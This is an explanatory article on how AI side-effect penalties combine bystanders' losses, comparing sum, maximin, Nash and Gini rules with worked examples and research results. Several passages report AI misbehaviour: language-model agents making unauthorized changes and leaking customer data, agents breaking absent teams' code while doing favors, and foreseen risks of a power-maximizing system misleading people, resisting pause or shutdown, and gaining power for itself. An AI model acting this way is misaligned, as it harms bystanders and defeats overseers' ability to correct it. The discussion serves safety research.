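# Combining Bystanders' Losses in AI Side-Effect Penalties: Sum, Maximin, Nash and Gini Rules

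## What a considerate side-effect penalty is and what it has to combine

A considerate side-effect penalty is a term in an AI agent's reward that lowers the reward when the agent's actions leave bystanders worse off. Bystanders are people the agent affects but does not work for. If a robot cooks for one student in a shared kitchen, everyone else who uses the kitchen is a bystander. When several bystanders can lose something, the designer has to combine their losses into one number, because the usual training methods use a single reward number per step. The rule for combining losses determines which bystanders the agent protects when it cannot protect them all.

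### States, rewards and value functions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in a *state*, a full description of its surroundings. It takes an *action*, moves to a new state and receives a *reward*, a number the designer has assigned to that step. A kitchen robot might receive −1 for every action, so it does best by finishing its dish quickly. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. A *terminal state* is one the agent cannot leave and where it earns no further reward. The kitchen robot reaches one when it has finished cooking and left the kitchen.

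A *value function* gives, for each state, the total reward that someone can expect from that state onwards under the policy they follow:

V(s) = expected value of (next reward + γ × the reward after that + γ² × the one after that + …)

The discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a student cooks after the robot, also receives −1 per action, and needs five actions when the kitchen is tidy. With γ = 1, the tidy kitchen has a value of −5 to the student. If the robot has left the salt on a high shelf and the student needs one more action to get it, the value is −6. The robot has reduced the kitchen's value to the student by 1, whatever the robot was trying to cook.

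### Side effects as other people's losses

A negative side effect is damage that an agent does while pursuing its goal because whoever described the goal left something out. The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase standing on the shortest path between two points. One family of remedies penalizes the agent for reducing what it can do afterwards. This measure fails when bystanders differ from the agent. For example, a robot has no allergies, so it isn't penalized for leaving peanut dust on the worktop, even if a bystander is allergic to peanuts.

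*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had pointed to a different target: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2022) starts from that passage. On this view, an agent should avoid harm to others, which economists call a negative externality, and the natural measure of that harm is the fall in other people's value functions.

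Agents built on large language models still have the underlying problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of eleven such models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made a change that the user had not authorized. Even among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% contained such a change. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail test in which, when a lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents wrote to that customer's account and leaked that customer's data.

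Counting unauthorized changes doesn't measure how much harm they do. A needless comment on an internal ticket counts the same as a confidential email sent to the wrong client. A considerate penalty requires a measure of how much each bystander loses.

### The considerate reward

In the setting of Alamdari and colleagues, the agent acts first. The bystanders act after it has finished, and they follow fixed policies and do not learn. For a step that leads from state s by action a to state s′, the agent receives:

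- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal;
- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(𝒱, P, s′), if s′ is terminal.

Here r₁ is the agent's reward for its own task. The set 𝒱 contains the value functions that bystanders might have, and P gives the probability of each. The function F combines the values that these functions assign to the final state s′ into one number. The agent receives F only once, at the last step, for the condition in which it leaves the world to others. An agent that expects a negative F may therefore have a reason never to finish, which is a problem for training.

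The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and the bystanders' values count, respectively. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives an ordinary agent that ignores bystanders, and setting α₁ = 0 makes the agent ignore its own task reward.

Alamdari and colleagues tried three versions of F. The simplest is an average of the values, each weighted by its probability:

F = P(V₁) · V₁(s′) + P(V₂) · V₂(s′) + …

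The second version takes the lowest value in the set. The third is again the average, but with each value capped at its level in the initial state, so the agent gains nothing by making a bystander better off than before. Under the first two versions, F is not only a penalty, since the agent can also raise it by helping bystanders.

The set 𝒱 may contain one value function for each of several people, several guesses about a single person, or a mixture, and the formula treats them all alike. A later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), calls F an aggregation function. It names two rules from welfare economics, maximin and the generalized Gini rule, as alternatives to summing when the designer can tell the individuals apart.

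### The kitchen experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the simplest version of F, with both caring coefficients at 1, in a gridworld, a simulated space of squares in which an agent moves and handles objects. The space was a kitchen, and every action cost the acting agent 1. After it had prepared its meal, a second agent came in to prepare another. There were four scenarios:

- *Salad*: the first agent takes ingredients from the fridge. If it does not close the door, the remaining food spoils.
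- *Peanut*: cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step cleans it, but the next agent has an allergy and needs a kitchen that someone has disinfected, which takes two.
- *Salt*: the next agent needs the salt shaker back on the shelves. The first agent is tall and can use the top shelf, which the next agent reaches only with extra effort.
- *Cookies*: the next agent wants to bake and must first spend two steps preheating the oven. The first agent has no use for the oven.

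The comparison included an agent with no penalty and an agent modelled on earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. The second agent also considered future tasks, but valued them as if it would have to do them itself. The table gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next agent, relative to what each would have needed from the initial state without regard to others. An ∞ means that the next agent could not complete its task.

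| Agent's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Future tasks, valued as its own | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Future tasks, valued as the next agent's | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

The last two rows differ in *Peanut* and *Salt*, where the two agents have different bodies. An agent that valued the kitchen as its own future workplace cleaned but did not disinfect in *Peanut*, and put the salt on the top shelf in *Salt*. The considerate agent took one more step in *Peanut* and none in *Salt*, and the next agent lost nothing in either.

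*Cookies* shows how the caring coefficient, α₂, affects behavior. By turning on the oven, the first agent loses 1 and spares the next agent a loss of 2. Leaving discounting aside, the first agent gains from doing so if 2α₂ is more than 1, so it turns the oven on at α₂ = 1 but not at α₂ = 0.4. A higher α₂ is not always better. Alamdari and colleagues raised it gradually in another gridworld, where two agents, one after the other, built boxes in a workshop with a single key. Just above zero, the first agent began to return the key, with little or no loss to itself. At high settings it hauled materials for the second agent, and the two agents' average reward fell.

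This is an early result from a very small world. The first agent knew the next agent's value function exactly, which no deployed system does. Each kitchen scenario also had only one bystander, so the experiment supports counting a bystander's loss but provides no evidence about how to combine several bystanders' losses.

### A penalty for language-model agents

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports an experiment closer to present practice. Two language-model agents worked on separate programming tasks in a shared code repository, and one needed a change in a file that the other owned. The rules required the change to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer had stopped answering. The file's owner often made the change anyway, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favor.

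The bystanders were teams whose services used the same files but who had no agent present. In the tasks that matter here, the obvious way of doing the favor broke one of those services, while a more careful way would have served the first agent equally well. In one task, the owner raised the page-size limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service in the repository, when it could have added a separate limit for the one service that needed it.

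The experimenters then changed the scoring rule in the agents' instructions. Each agent still earned 10 points for every test its own work passed, but now lost 10 for every test of the absent teams that failed. Over 20 runs of ten tasks each, all with the same model, the share of favors that harmed an absent team fell from 43.9% (68 of 155) to 24.1% (34 of 141). The owner also cooperated less, doing favors on 70.5% of the tasks, down from 77.5%, and the other agent's success rate dropped by the same seven points. Some of the lost help had been harmless. In one task, the owner made a safe change without the penalty, but with the penalty it only endorsed the proposal and left the file alone.

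Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about penalties. The agents only read about the new reward and were not trained on it. They also received a running record of the harm they had done, and this information may account for much of the penalty's success. When Choudhury and colleagues gave agents detailed reports of the failures they had caused, with no points at stake, the harmful share fell to 20.7% and the favor rate rose to 87.0%.

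The scoring also involved a choice about how to combine the teams' losses. Each repository had three absent teams, and the penalty added up failed tests across all of them, so three failures for one team drew the same penalty as one failure for each team. The experiment did not compare this sum rule with any other.

### Six ways to combine

The rules below all take the same inputs for each of n bystanders. The *level* vᵢ is bystander i's value after the agent has acted. The *baseline* bᵢ is the value we measure i's loss against, such as i's value in the initial state. The *loss* ℓᵢ is bᵢ − vᵢ, or zero if bystander i has lost nothing. Bracketed subscripts rank the levels from lowest to highest, so v₍₁₎ is the level of the worst-off bystander.

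| Rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add up all levels; the highest total is best. | v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ |
| Maximin | Look only at the worst-off bystander; the highest such level is best. | v₍₁₎ |
| Minimax loss | Look only at the largest loss; the smallest such loss is best. | max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) |
| Leximin | Apply maximin, and break ties by the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. | compare (v₍₁₎, v₍₂₎, …, v₍ₙ₎) from the left |
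| Nash product | Multiply the levels, each measured above a disagreement point dᵢ that counts as zero; the highest product is best. | (v₁ − d₁) × … × (vₙ − dₙ) |
| Generalized Gini | Add up the levels with larger weights for worse-off ranks; the highest total is best. | w₁v₍₁₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > … > wₙ > 0 |

Most of these rules come from welfare economics, and researchers have already applied several of them to value functions. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the minimum, the generalized Gini rule and the Nash product to the value functions of several agents, which are the quantities that F has to combine. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) take the nth root of the Nash product to get a geometric mean, which changes its scale but not how it ranks plans.

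The generalized Gini rule is a family of rules. Its limiting cases are the sum rule, which weights all ranks equally, and maximin, which puts all the weight on the lowest rank (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*).

### Four bystanders and four plans

Suppose an agent can complete its task in four ways that all give it the same reward, so its choice depends on F alone. Bystanders A, B and C each start with a value of 20, and D starts with 8. The disagreement point is zero for everyone. Bold type marks the best plan in each column.

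| | A | B | C | D | Sum of levels | Largest loss | Lowest level | Product of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 68 | – | 8 | 64,000 |
| Plan 1 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 8 | **54** | 14 | 6 | 19,200 |
| Plan 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 52 | **4** | 4 | 16,384 |
| Plan 3 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 50 | 6 | **8** | 21,952 |
| Plan 4 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 53 | 5 | 7 | **25,200** |

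Each plan is best under at least one rule. Plan 1 puts the entire loss on C and has the highest sum, 54. Plan 2 takes 4 from each bystander, including D, and has the smallest maximum loss. Plan 3 leaves D untouched and is best under maximin, with a lowest level of 8. It is also best under leximin, since no other plan ties with its lowest level. Plan 4 has the highest Nash product, 25,200. Under the generalized Gini rule, the best plan depends on the weights chosen.

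### Three tests of a rule

Economists judge such rules by general requirements, and three of them recur throughout the literature on fair reinforcement learning.

*Anonymity*, also called symmetry or impartiality, requires the score to stay the same when two bystanders swap levels. For example, levels of 20, 20, 6 and 8 must score the same as 6, 20, 20 and 8.

The *Pareto principle* requires that a plan score higher than another if it leaves no bystander worse off and at least one better off. A rule that considered only equality would violate this principle. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that without it, giving everyone nothing would be as good as giving everyone 100.

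The *Pigou–Dalton principle* concerns transfers. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the transfer in question as a payment from a richer person to a poorer one that does not reverse their ranking, and the principle requires that it count as an improvement. Fan and colleagues state this formally. Take two outcomes v and v′ that are equal except that vᵢ = v′ᵢ + δ and vⱼ = v′ⱼ − δ, where v′ⱼ − v′ᵢ > δ > 0. Then v must score higher than v′. In words, j was ahead of i by more than δ, and δ has passed from j to i. (Siddique and colleagues print the inequality with i and j exchanged, which is a slip, since their text describes the same transfer from better-off to worse-off.)

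The sum rule passes the first two tests but generally fails the third. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about linear rules, which include the sum rule. Moving 5 from A to C in Plan 1 changes the levels to 15, 20, 11 and 8. The total is still 54, so the sum rule doesn't count the change as an improvement.

The Pareto principle alone does not rank any of the four plans above another, because each plan is better than every other for at least one bystander. Together, though, the tests rank one pair. Plan 2 has levels 16, 16, 16 and 4. Moving 1 from A to D and then 1 from B to D gives 15, 15, 16 and 6, and both moves are Pigou–Dalton transfers. Raising D by 1 without lowering anyone else, which the Pareto principle counts as an improvement, then gives Plan 4. Any rule that scores levels and passes the tests must therefore put Plan 4 above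 Plan 2. Minimax loss puts Plan 2 first because it compares how far bystanders fall from their baselines, not the levels at which they end up. The tests do not rank Plans 1, 3 and 4 against one another, so two rules that pass every test can still disagree about their order.

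## Separating one person's possible goals from several people's interests

The four plans affect four people, but the set 𝒱 in the considerate reward of Alamdari and colleagues can also hold guesses about what a single person wants. P(V) is then the probability that V is the correct guess. When 𝒱 covers several bystanders who will all be there, P(V) can only be a weight that sets how much the person described by V counts.

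One of their gridworld experiments shows why it matters whether the agent is considering several people or one person's possible goals. An agent takes the only key to a mail room, collects a package and must leave the key in one of three places. Five others may want a package afterwards, and the agent gives each the same probability of being the next to try. Two of the five can reach the nearest place, four can reach the second, and all five can reach the third, which is far away. With the caring coefficient α₂ at 1, the agent chose the nearest place. At 5 it chose the second, where one of the five could never get the key, and at 25 it chose the third. If the five had instead been guesses about a single colleague's access rights, choosing the second place would have given that colleague a 20% risk of missing a package.

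### The four plans as one person's gamble

Suppose that A, B, C and D are four goals that one student might have, rather than four people, and that each goal has a probability of 1/4. The student will use the kitchen next, and the agent does not know what they want to cook. The student's expected value under each plan is a quarter of that plan's total: 13.5 under Plan 1, 13 under Plan 2, 12.5 under Plan 3 and 13.25 under Plan 4.

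With one student, C is a possible goal rather than a person, so Plan 1 does not sacrifice one person for others. Compared with Plan 3, Plan 1 leaves the student 6 better off if the goal is A or B, 8 worse off if it is C, and equally well off if it is D. The agent is gambling on the student's behalf without asking, but any gain or loss falls to that same student.

This gamble is the better choice under expected utility theory, which ranks options by their probability-weighted value. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, defends the theory by showing that maximin leads a single person to bad choices. Someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning,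 nobody could ever cross a street. The worst-case version of F has this defect when 𝒱 describes one person, because it takes the lowest value among all functions with a probability above zero, however small.

The theory works only if the numbers measure how much each outcome matters to the person. Harsanyi infers this from choices under risk. For example, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 cares at least a thousand times as much about the $1,000 as about the $5. A value function that counts kitchen steps may not measure this. If a delay of ten steps makes the student miss a train, a loss of 14 is far more than twice as bad as a loss of 7.

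### The objection that people are separate

Rawls (1971) gives grounds for rejecting the same justification of Plan 1 when A, B, C and D are people. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, he notes that a person may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later. He argues that utilitarians extend this principle to a whole society by imagining an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were the spectator's own and arranges them into one system. On this view, how satisfaction is spread among people matters no more in itself than how one person spreads it over a lifetime. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In Plan 1, C loses 14 and gets nothing back, while others gain. People who regard one another as equals would have no reason to accept a lasting loss on those terms.

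Harsanyi's reply keeps the impartial viewpoint but changes how it works. Imagine choosing between societies without knowing which of the n people in them you will be, with a chance of 1/n of being each. If you maximize your expected utility, you will choose the society with the highest average utility. Applied to the four plans, you would have a 1/4 chance of being each bystander, and Plan 1 would give you 13.5, the most on offer. (Harsanyi also proved an aggregation theorem that supports summing without this imagined choice.)

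Rawls uses a similar device, the *original position*, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, but he objects to using probabilities there that aren't based on evidence. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using them. Suppose someone must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever bet they choose, they act as if the outcome they bet on had a probability of at least 1/2. Someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if they were almost certain to become the worst-off person, and Harsanyi sees no justification for so high a probability.

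This argument is strong as an account of choice under uncertainty but weaker as an answer to the charge about persons. The imagined choice turns a table of four people into a table of one person with four possible goals, and the dispute is over whether that conversion is legitimate. The student's probabilities describe something the agent doesn't know. With four known bystanders, the agent has no such uncertainty, since A and B keep 20 and C falls to 6. Harsanyi allows that the equal probabilities can also express a purely moral principle, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. Someone who rejects Plan 1 for four people has therefore made no mistake about probability. They think C still has a complaint, even though C might have been A in an imagined choice.

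Rawls's objection isn't enough on its own to select another rule. Harsanyi points out that everyone except the worst-off can also object to a rule that counts only the worst-off. Under Plan 3, for example, A and B each end 1 lower than under Plan 4, and C ends 2 lower, so that D can keep 1 more. Rawls also limits his theory to the major institutions of a society and warns that its principles may not suit private associations or smaller groups, so applying it to a robot in a shared kitchen is at best an extension of the theory.

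### An expectation inside, a fairness rule outside

A designer can respect the distinction without settling the dispute, by using one operation for uncertainty about a person and another for conflicts between people. The more detailed reward of Alamdari and colleagues gives each person i a separate list of possible value functions Vᵢ₁, Vᵢ₂ and so on. In general form:

- uᵢ(s′) = P(Vᵢ₁) · Vᵢ₁(s′) + P(Vᵢ₂) · Vᵢ₂(s′) + …
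- F(s′) = W(u₁(s′), …, uₙ(s′))

The first line is an expectation over one person's possible goals, and each person's probabilities add up to 1. In the second line, W can be any rule for combining people's interests, such as the sum, maximin or the Nash product. Alamdari and colleagues wrote out the case where W is a sum with a separate caring coefficient for each person.

They also tested the separate coefficients in a gridworld where the shortest path to an exit crossed one agent's garden, and that agent lost 20 whenever someone walked through it. With the garden owner's coefficient at 0, the acting agent crossed the garden. At 1 it walked around, and at 10 it built a fence at a loss of 50, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too. In this form, a coefficient sets how much a person matters and a probability describes what the person wants. The single list uses P for both.

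A small example shows how the single list goes wrong. The agent knows what bystander E wants but has four hypotheses about what bystander F wants. It can leave the kitchen in condition X or condition Y.

| | E | F, goal 1 | F, goal 2 | F, goal 3 | F, goal 4 | Average of all five | Average of E and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 | **8.8** | 7 |
| Y | 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7.2 | **9** |

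If the designer puts all five value functions in one list with equal weights, X wins by 8.8 to 7.2. F then gets four times as much weight as E, only because the agent knows less about F. Averaging over F's goals first gives F a level of 10 under X and 6 under Y. Y then wins under an average of the two people, and it also wins by 6 to 4 under maximin. For an average, the designer could instead keep the single list and give E a weight of 1/2 and each of F's goals 1/8. Reweighting doesn't help with a worst-case rule, since the weights don't affect the minimum.

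Taking the worst case over F's possible goals causes a different problem. Suppose that condition X gives E a level of 9 and F a level of 10, except that F has a 1% chance of having an unusual goal under which F's level is 0. Condition Y gives everyone 3 whatever F's goal is. The minimum over a single list of people and possible goals is 0 for X and 3 for Y, so the agent chooses Y. E then loses 6 and F loses almost 7 in expectation because of a goal that F almost certainly does not have. If the agent instead takes the expectation over each person's possible goals before taking the minimum over people, F's level under X is 9.9, E is the worst off at 9, and the agent chooses X. An expectation can still protect against rare disasters. If the 1% case were a severe allergy with a value of −1,000, F's expected level under X would be −0.1, and the agent would choose Y.

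The nested form also has a weakness. Suppose two plans affect two people. The first gives one person 10 and the other 0. Who gets the 10 depends on goals the agent cannot observe, and each person is equally likely to get it. The second plan gives both people 4 for certain. Maximin over expected levels ranks the first plan higher, by 5 to 4, although someone is certain to end up with 0. Taking the minimum for each combination of goals, and then the expectation, ranks the second plan higher, by 4 to 0. A designer who cares about how people actually end up may prefer to take the minimum first.

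### Penalties on one agent's own possible goals

Two well-known methods against side effects also combine many value functions, but all the functions belong to the acting agent. *Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, starts from the worry that the designer has specified the agent's reward wrongly and will want to correct it. The agent should therefore remain able to pursue other rewards. For a set of auxiliary reward functions, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect under function i after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is:

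|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

The agent receives its task reward minus this penalty, which is divided by a scaling term and multiplied by a coefficient λ. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary functions at random, 30 by default, and found that as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. They attribute this to a correlation between goals, since breaking or blocking something reduces the agent's ability to pursue many goals at once, probably including the correct one.

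Because these are possible goals for one agent, summing over them sacrifices nobody. The sum isn't an expected value, because the vertical bars make gains count as well as losses. A gain of 3 on one goal and a loss of 3 on another add up to a penalty of 6. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains because an agent that evades being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Applied to bystanders' values, the same formula would penalize the cooking robot for preheating the next person's oven.

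The second method rewards an agent for staying able to complete future tasks. Alamdari and colleagues modelled a comparison agent on it in their kitchen environment. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) treat every state of the environment as an equally likely future goal. The value of a goal is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach it, and the auxiliary reward is proportional to the average of these values. An agent that breaks a vase loses the value of every future task that involves the vase.

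Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a flaw in the basic method with the example of a person eating. Once the food is gone, the agent can no longer complete tasks that involve it, so it has an incentive to take the food away. They remove this incentive by comparing the agent with one that follows a default course, such as doing nothing, and ignoring tasks that the default would have made impossible. They prove that this works in deterministic environments. The agent then leaves the food alone, but the calculation still doesn't include the eater's interest in it.

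### Measuring a person's power in bits

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham use one rule to combine a single person's possible goals and another to combine different people's interests. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system with no task of its own that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version largely from axioms. The system forms no beliefs about what people want, because Heitzig and Potham doubt that it could identify changing human goals. It only needs a model of how people would act if they had a given goal.

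The 2026 version builds its measure in three stages. A goal is a set of states a person might want to bring about. The person's *goal-attainment capability* C is 1 if the goal is already attained and 0 if the person cannot reach it. Otherwise, C is a discount factor times the expected capability at the next time step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that someone is certain to reach in two time steps has a capability of 0.81. The calculation uses the person's likely behavior, including mistakes, so confusing someone with too many options can lower their capability.

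*Individual power* combines the capabilities of one person for all possible goals:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …), with ζ > 1

The unit is the bit. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so two options make 1 bit and eight make 3. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. *Aggregate power* then combines the individual power of all n people:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)), with ξ > 0

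At ξ = 1, each term in the bracket is one divided by that person's effective number of options. A person with one option contributes 1, a person with two contributes 1/2, and a person with a thousand contributes 1/1000. P rises as the total of these terms falls. The full objective also averages P over time and over uncertain futures. The system favors actions that score well but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure leaves something out.

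### Concentration within a person, equality between people

Both formulas are derived in a similar way. An independence axiom requires the measure to depend on a sum of separately transformed terms. A second axiom requires the ranking of states to stay the same if every goal takes longer to reach, which multiplies all capabilities by a common factor. For the sum over goals, only powers of C satisfy this requirement. For the sum over people, the common factor becomes a common subtraction of bits, so only exponential and linear functions satisfy it. An axiom about transfers then selects among these functions, in opposite directions for goals and people.

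Heitzig and Potham apply the Pigou–Dalton principle to power across people, so transferring power to a less powerful person must raise P. Only the exponential −2^(−ξI) satisfies this, because it rises steeply at low levels of I and flattens at high ones. They reverse the principle across one person's goals, where moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise I. This requires ζ to be greater than 1. At ζ = 2, two goals with capabilities of 0.5 each give I = −1 bit, while capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about −0.29 bits.

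Their reason for the reversal is that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. A person who becomes less able to achieve one goal and more able to achieve another can switch to the more reliable one, but someone whose power has gone to another person can't make that switch.

The four plans show how much this matters. For the single student, let a value of 20 stand for certain attainment, so that C is the value divided by 20. For four people, let 10 points stand for 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the results are:

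| | One student: expected value | One student: power I | Four people: aggregate power P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | **13.5** | **1.17** | −0.79 |
| Plan 2 | 13 | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Plan 3 | 12.5 | 0.70 | −0.77 |
| Plan 4 | 13.25 | 0.92 | **−0.72** |

Plan 1 is best for the student and second worst for four people. Individual power also ranks Plan 2 above Plan 4, although Plan 4 has the higher expected value, because Plan 2 makes three goals fairly reliable and leaves almost no chance of achieving the fourth. Expected utility, by contrast, does not depend on how a given total is spread over equally likely goals. A student whose goal was the fourth would be worse off under Plan 2, and a system without beliefs about goals could not take that into account. The result for four people depends on the unit. If each point stood for one bit, Plan 3 would have the highest P, as it does under maximin.

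### Protecting a person's last choice

A person with 1 bit can choose between two outcomes, and a person with 0 bits has no choice. Heitzig and Potham prove (Corollary 4.1) that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to k others who start at 1 bit each can offset one person's fall from 1 bit to 0.

The proof compares the sums inside the logarithm. Let c be the contribution of everyone whose power does not change.

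1. Before the change, k + 1 people have 1 bit each, so the sum is (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ) + c.
2. Since k + 1 is at most 2^ξ, this sum is at most 1 + c.
3. After the change, the person with 0 bits contributes 2⁰ = 1. The k others contribute something greater than zero, however powerful they have become, so the sum is greater than 1 + c.
4. The sum has risen, so P has fallen.

At ξ = 1, the value chosen in the 2025 version, the limit is k = 1. If two people have two options each, no gain to one makes up for reducing the other to a single option. But gains to two people can outweigh a third person's loss. If three people start at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one then falls to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, and P rises. Setting ξ = 2 protects a person against gains to three others, and ξ = 3 against gains to seven. Protection against gains to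 a million others requires a ξ of about 20, at which the measure depends almost entirely on the least powerful person.

The guarantee also assumes that the beneficiaries start at 1 bit. At ξ = 1, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 while raising another from 0 bits to 2 lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1.25, so P counts it as an improvement. Modest gains to others can offset losses that are further from the limit. In an example from the 2025 version, one person has k options, where k is large, and loses one. Giving two more options to someone else who has k makes up for this, as does giving five more to someone who has 2k.

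### The researchers' reservations

Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and cite this corollary as an example, but they defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. They also list possibly unwanted behavior that the objective might encourage. The system might mislead people about one another's intentions when accurate beliefs would make them coordinate worse. It might refuse to let people destroy it, or even pause it, if it predicts that they would lose too much power without its help. It might also gain more power for itself than for the people it serves.

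The experimental evidence is slight. In the 2025 version, a simulated robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person whose goal it did not know. With only one person in the simulation, the experiment could not test the formula for aggregate power. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large environments with real people and for independent attempts to make the approach fail. They expect disputes over who counts as human, and they warn that a flawed model of the world could lead the system to overestimate how much people can do.

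The choice of goals to list can also distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others. Suppose someone can reliably attain two goals, which counts as 1 bit. If the system's model divides one of them into seven variants, the same person has eight goals and 3 bits, though nothing in their life has changed. In a single list of value functions, extra hypotheses gave F extra votes, but here they make the person look more powerful, so P gives them less protection.

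One remedy Heitzig and Potham consider is to define the goals directly from the states in the model. They also suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an expectation based on the system's current beliefs, to use evidence about what people want. This would also help with the counting problem, because splitting a goal into seven variants would split its probability too, and the total would stay the same. But the system would again have to estimate what each person wants, which the approach was meant to avoid.

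## Deciding whether to count losses or levels

Once the agent has one number for each bystander under each plan, the designer must decide whether to apply the combining rule W to levels or losses. Of the six rules, only minimax loss requires losses by definition, but the designer can apply most of the others to losses too.

### When the baseline cancels out

Under the sum rule the choice makes no difference, provided that the baseline is fixed and a gain counts as a negative loss. The changes add up to:

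(b₁ − v₁) + … + (bₙ − vₙ) = (b₁ + … + bₙ) − (v₁ + … + vₙ)

The first bracket on the right is the same for every plan, so the plan with the smallest total fall also has the highest total level. In the running example, Plans 1 to 4 reduce the initial total of 68 by 14, 16, 18 and 15, so Plan 1 is best by either measure. With discounting, subtracting a baseline can change how long the agent prefers to take, because the agent receives F at its last step and a slower plan shrinks the constant bracket too.

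The other rules compare bystanders with one another, and subtracting a different baseline from each person's level changes that comparison. Minimax loss selects Plan 2, even though D starts with the least and drops from 8 to 4. Maximin on levels selects Plan 3, where D keeps 8. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the generalized Gini rule selects Plan 4 if the largest weight goes to the lowest level, but Plan 2 if it goes to the largest loss. The Nash product stops working if the baseline is its zero point, because everyone who loses contributes a negative factor, and two negative factors multiply to a positive number.

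This disagreement comes entirely from unequal starting points. If A, B, C and D had all started at 20, the bystander with the largest loss would also have the lowest level, so minimax loss and maximin would pick the same plan.

### Capping each value at its baseline

Alamdari and colleagues' third version of F truncates each value V(s′), replacing it with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. Since min(vᵢ, bᵢ) equals bᵢ − ℓᵢ, the sum of truncated values is the total baseline minus the total loss, and gains do not affect it.

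Truncation matters as soon as somebody gains. Suppose that in a fifth plan the robot uses C's ingredients to cook extra food for A.

| | A | B | C | D | Sum of levels | Sum of truncated levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 8 | 54 | **54** |
| Plan 4 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 53 | 53 |
| Plan 5 | 30 | 20 | 3 | 8 | **61** | 51 |

Without truncation, A's gain of 10 offsets more than half of C's loss of 17, and Plan 5 has the highest total of the five plans. With truncation, A counts as 20, and Plan 5 has a lower total than Plans 1, 2 and 4.

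Truncation still lets the agent impose a loss on one person to spare others smaller losses, so Plan 1 still scores best and C still bears the whole loss. It also compares only the final state with the first. In an earlier version of their paper, Alamdari and colleagues warn that the best policy may still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. For example, a robot could use up C's flour and wash C's pans, leaving C at 20. The penalty also wouldn't count damage that someone else repairs. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give the example of Alice, who robs Bob. They hold that she has harmed him even if someone else reimburses him, but comparing Bob's final value with his baseline would then show no loss.

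Anything a bystander has gained since the start is also unprotected. If a friend brings D groceries while the robot is cooking, raising D's value from 8 to 13, the robot can use up all the groceries without penalty.

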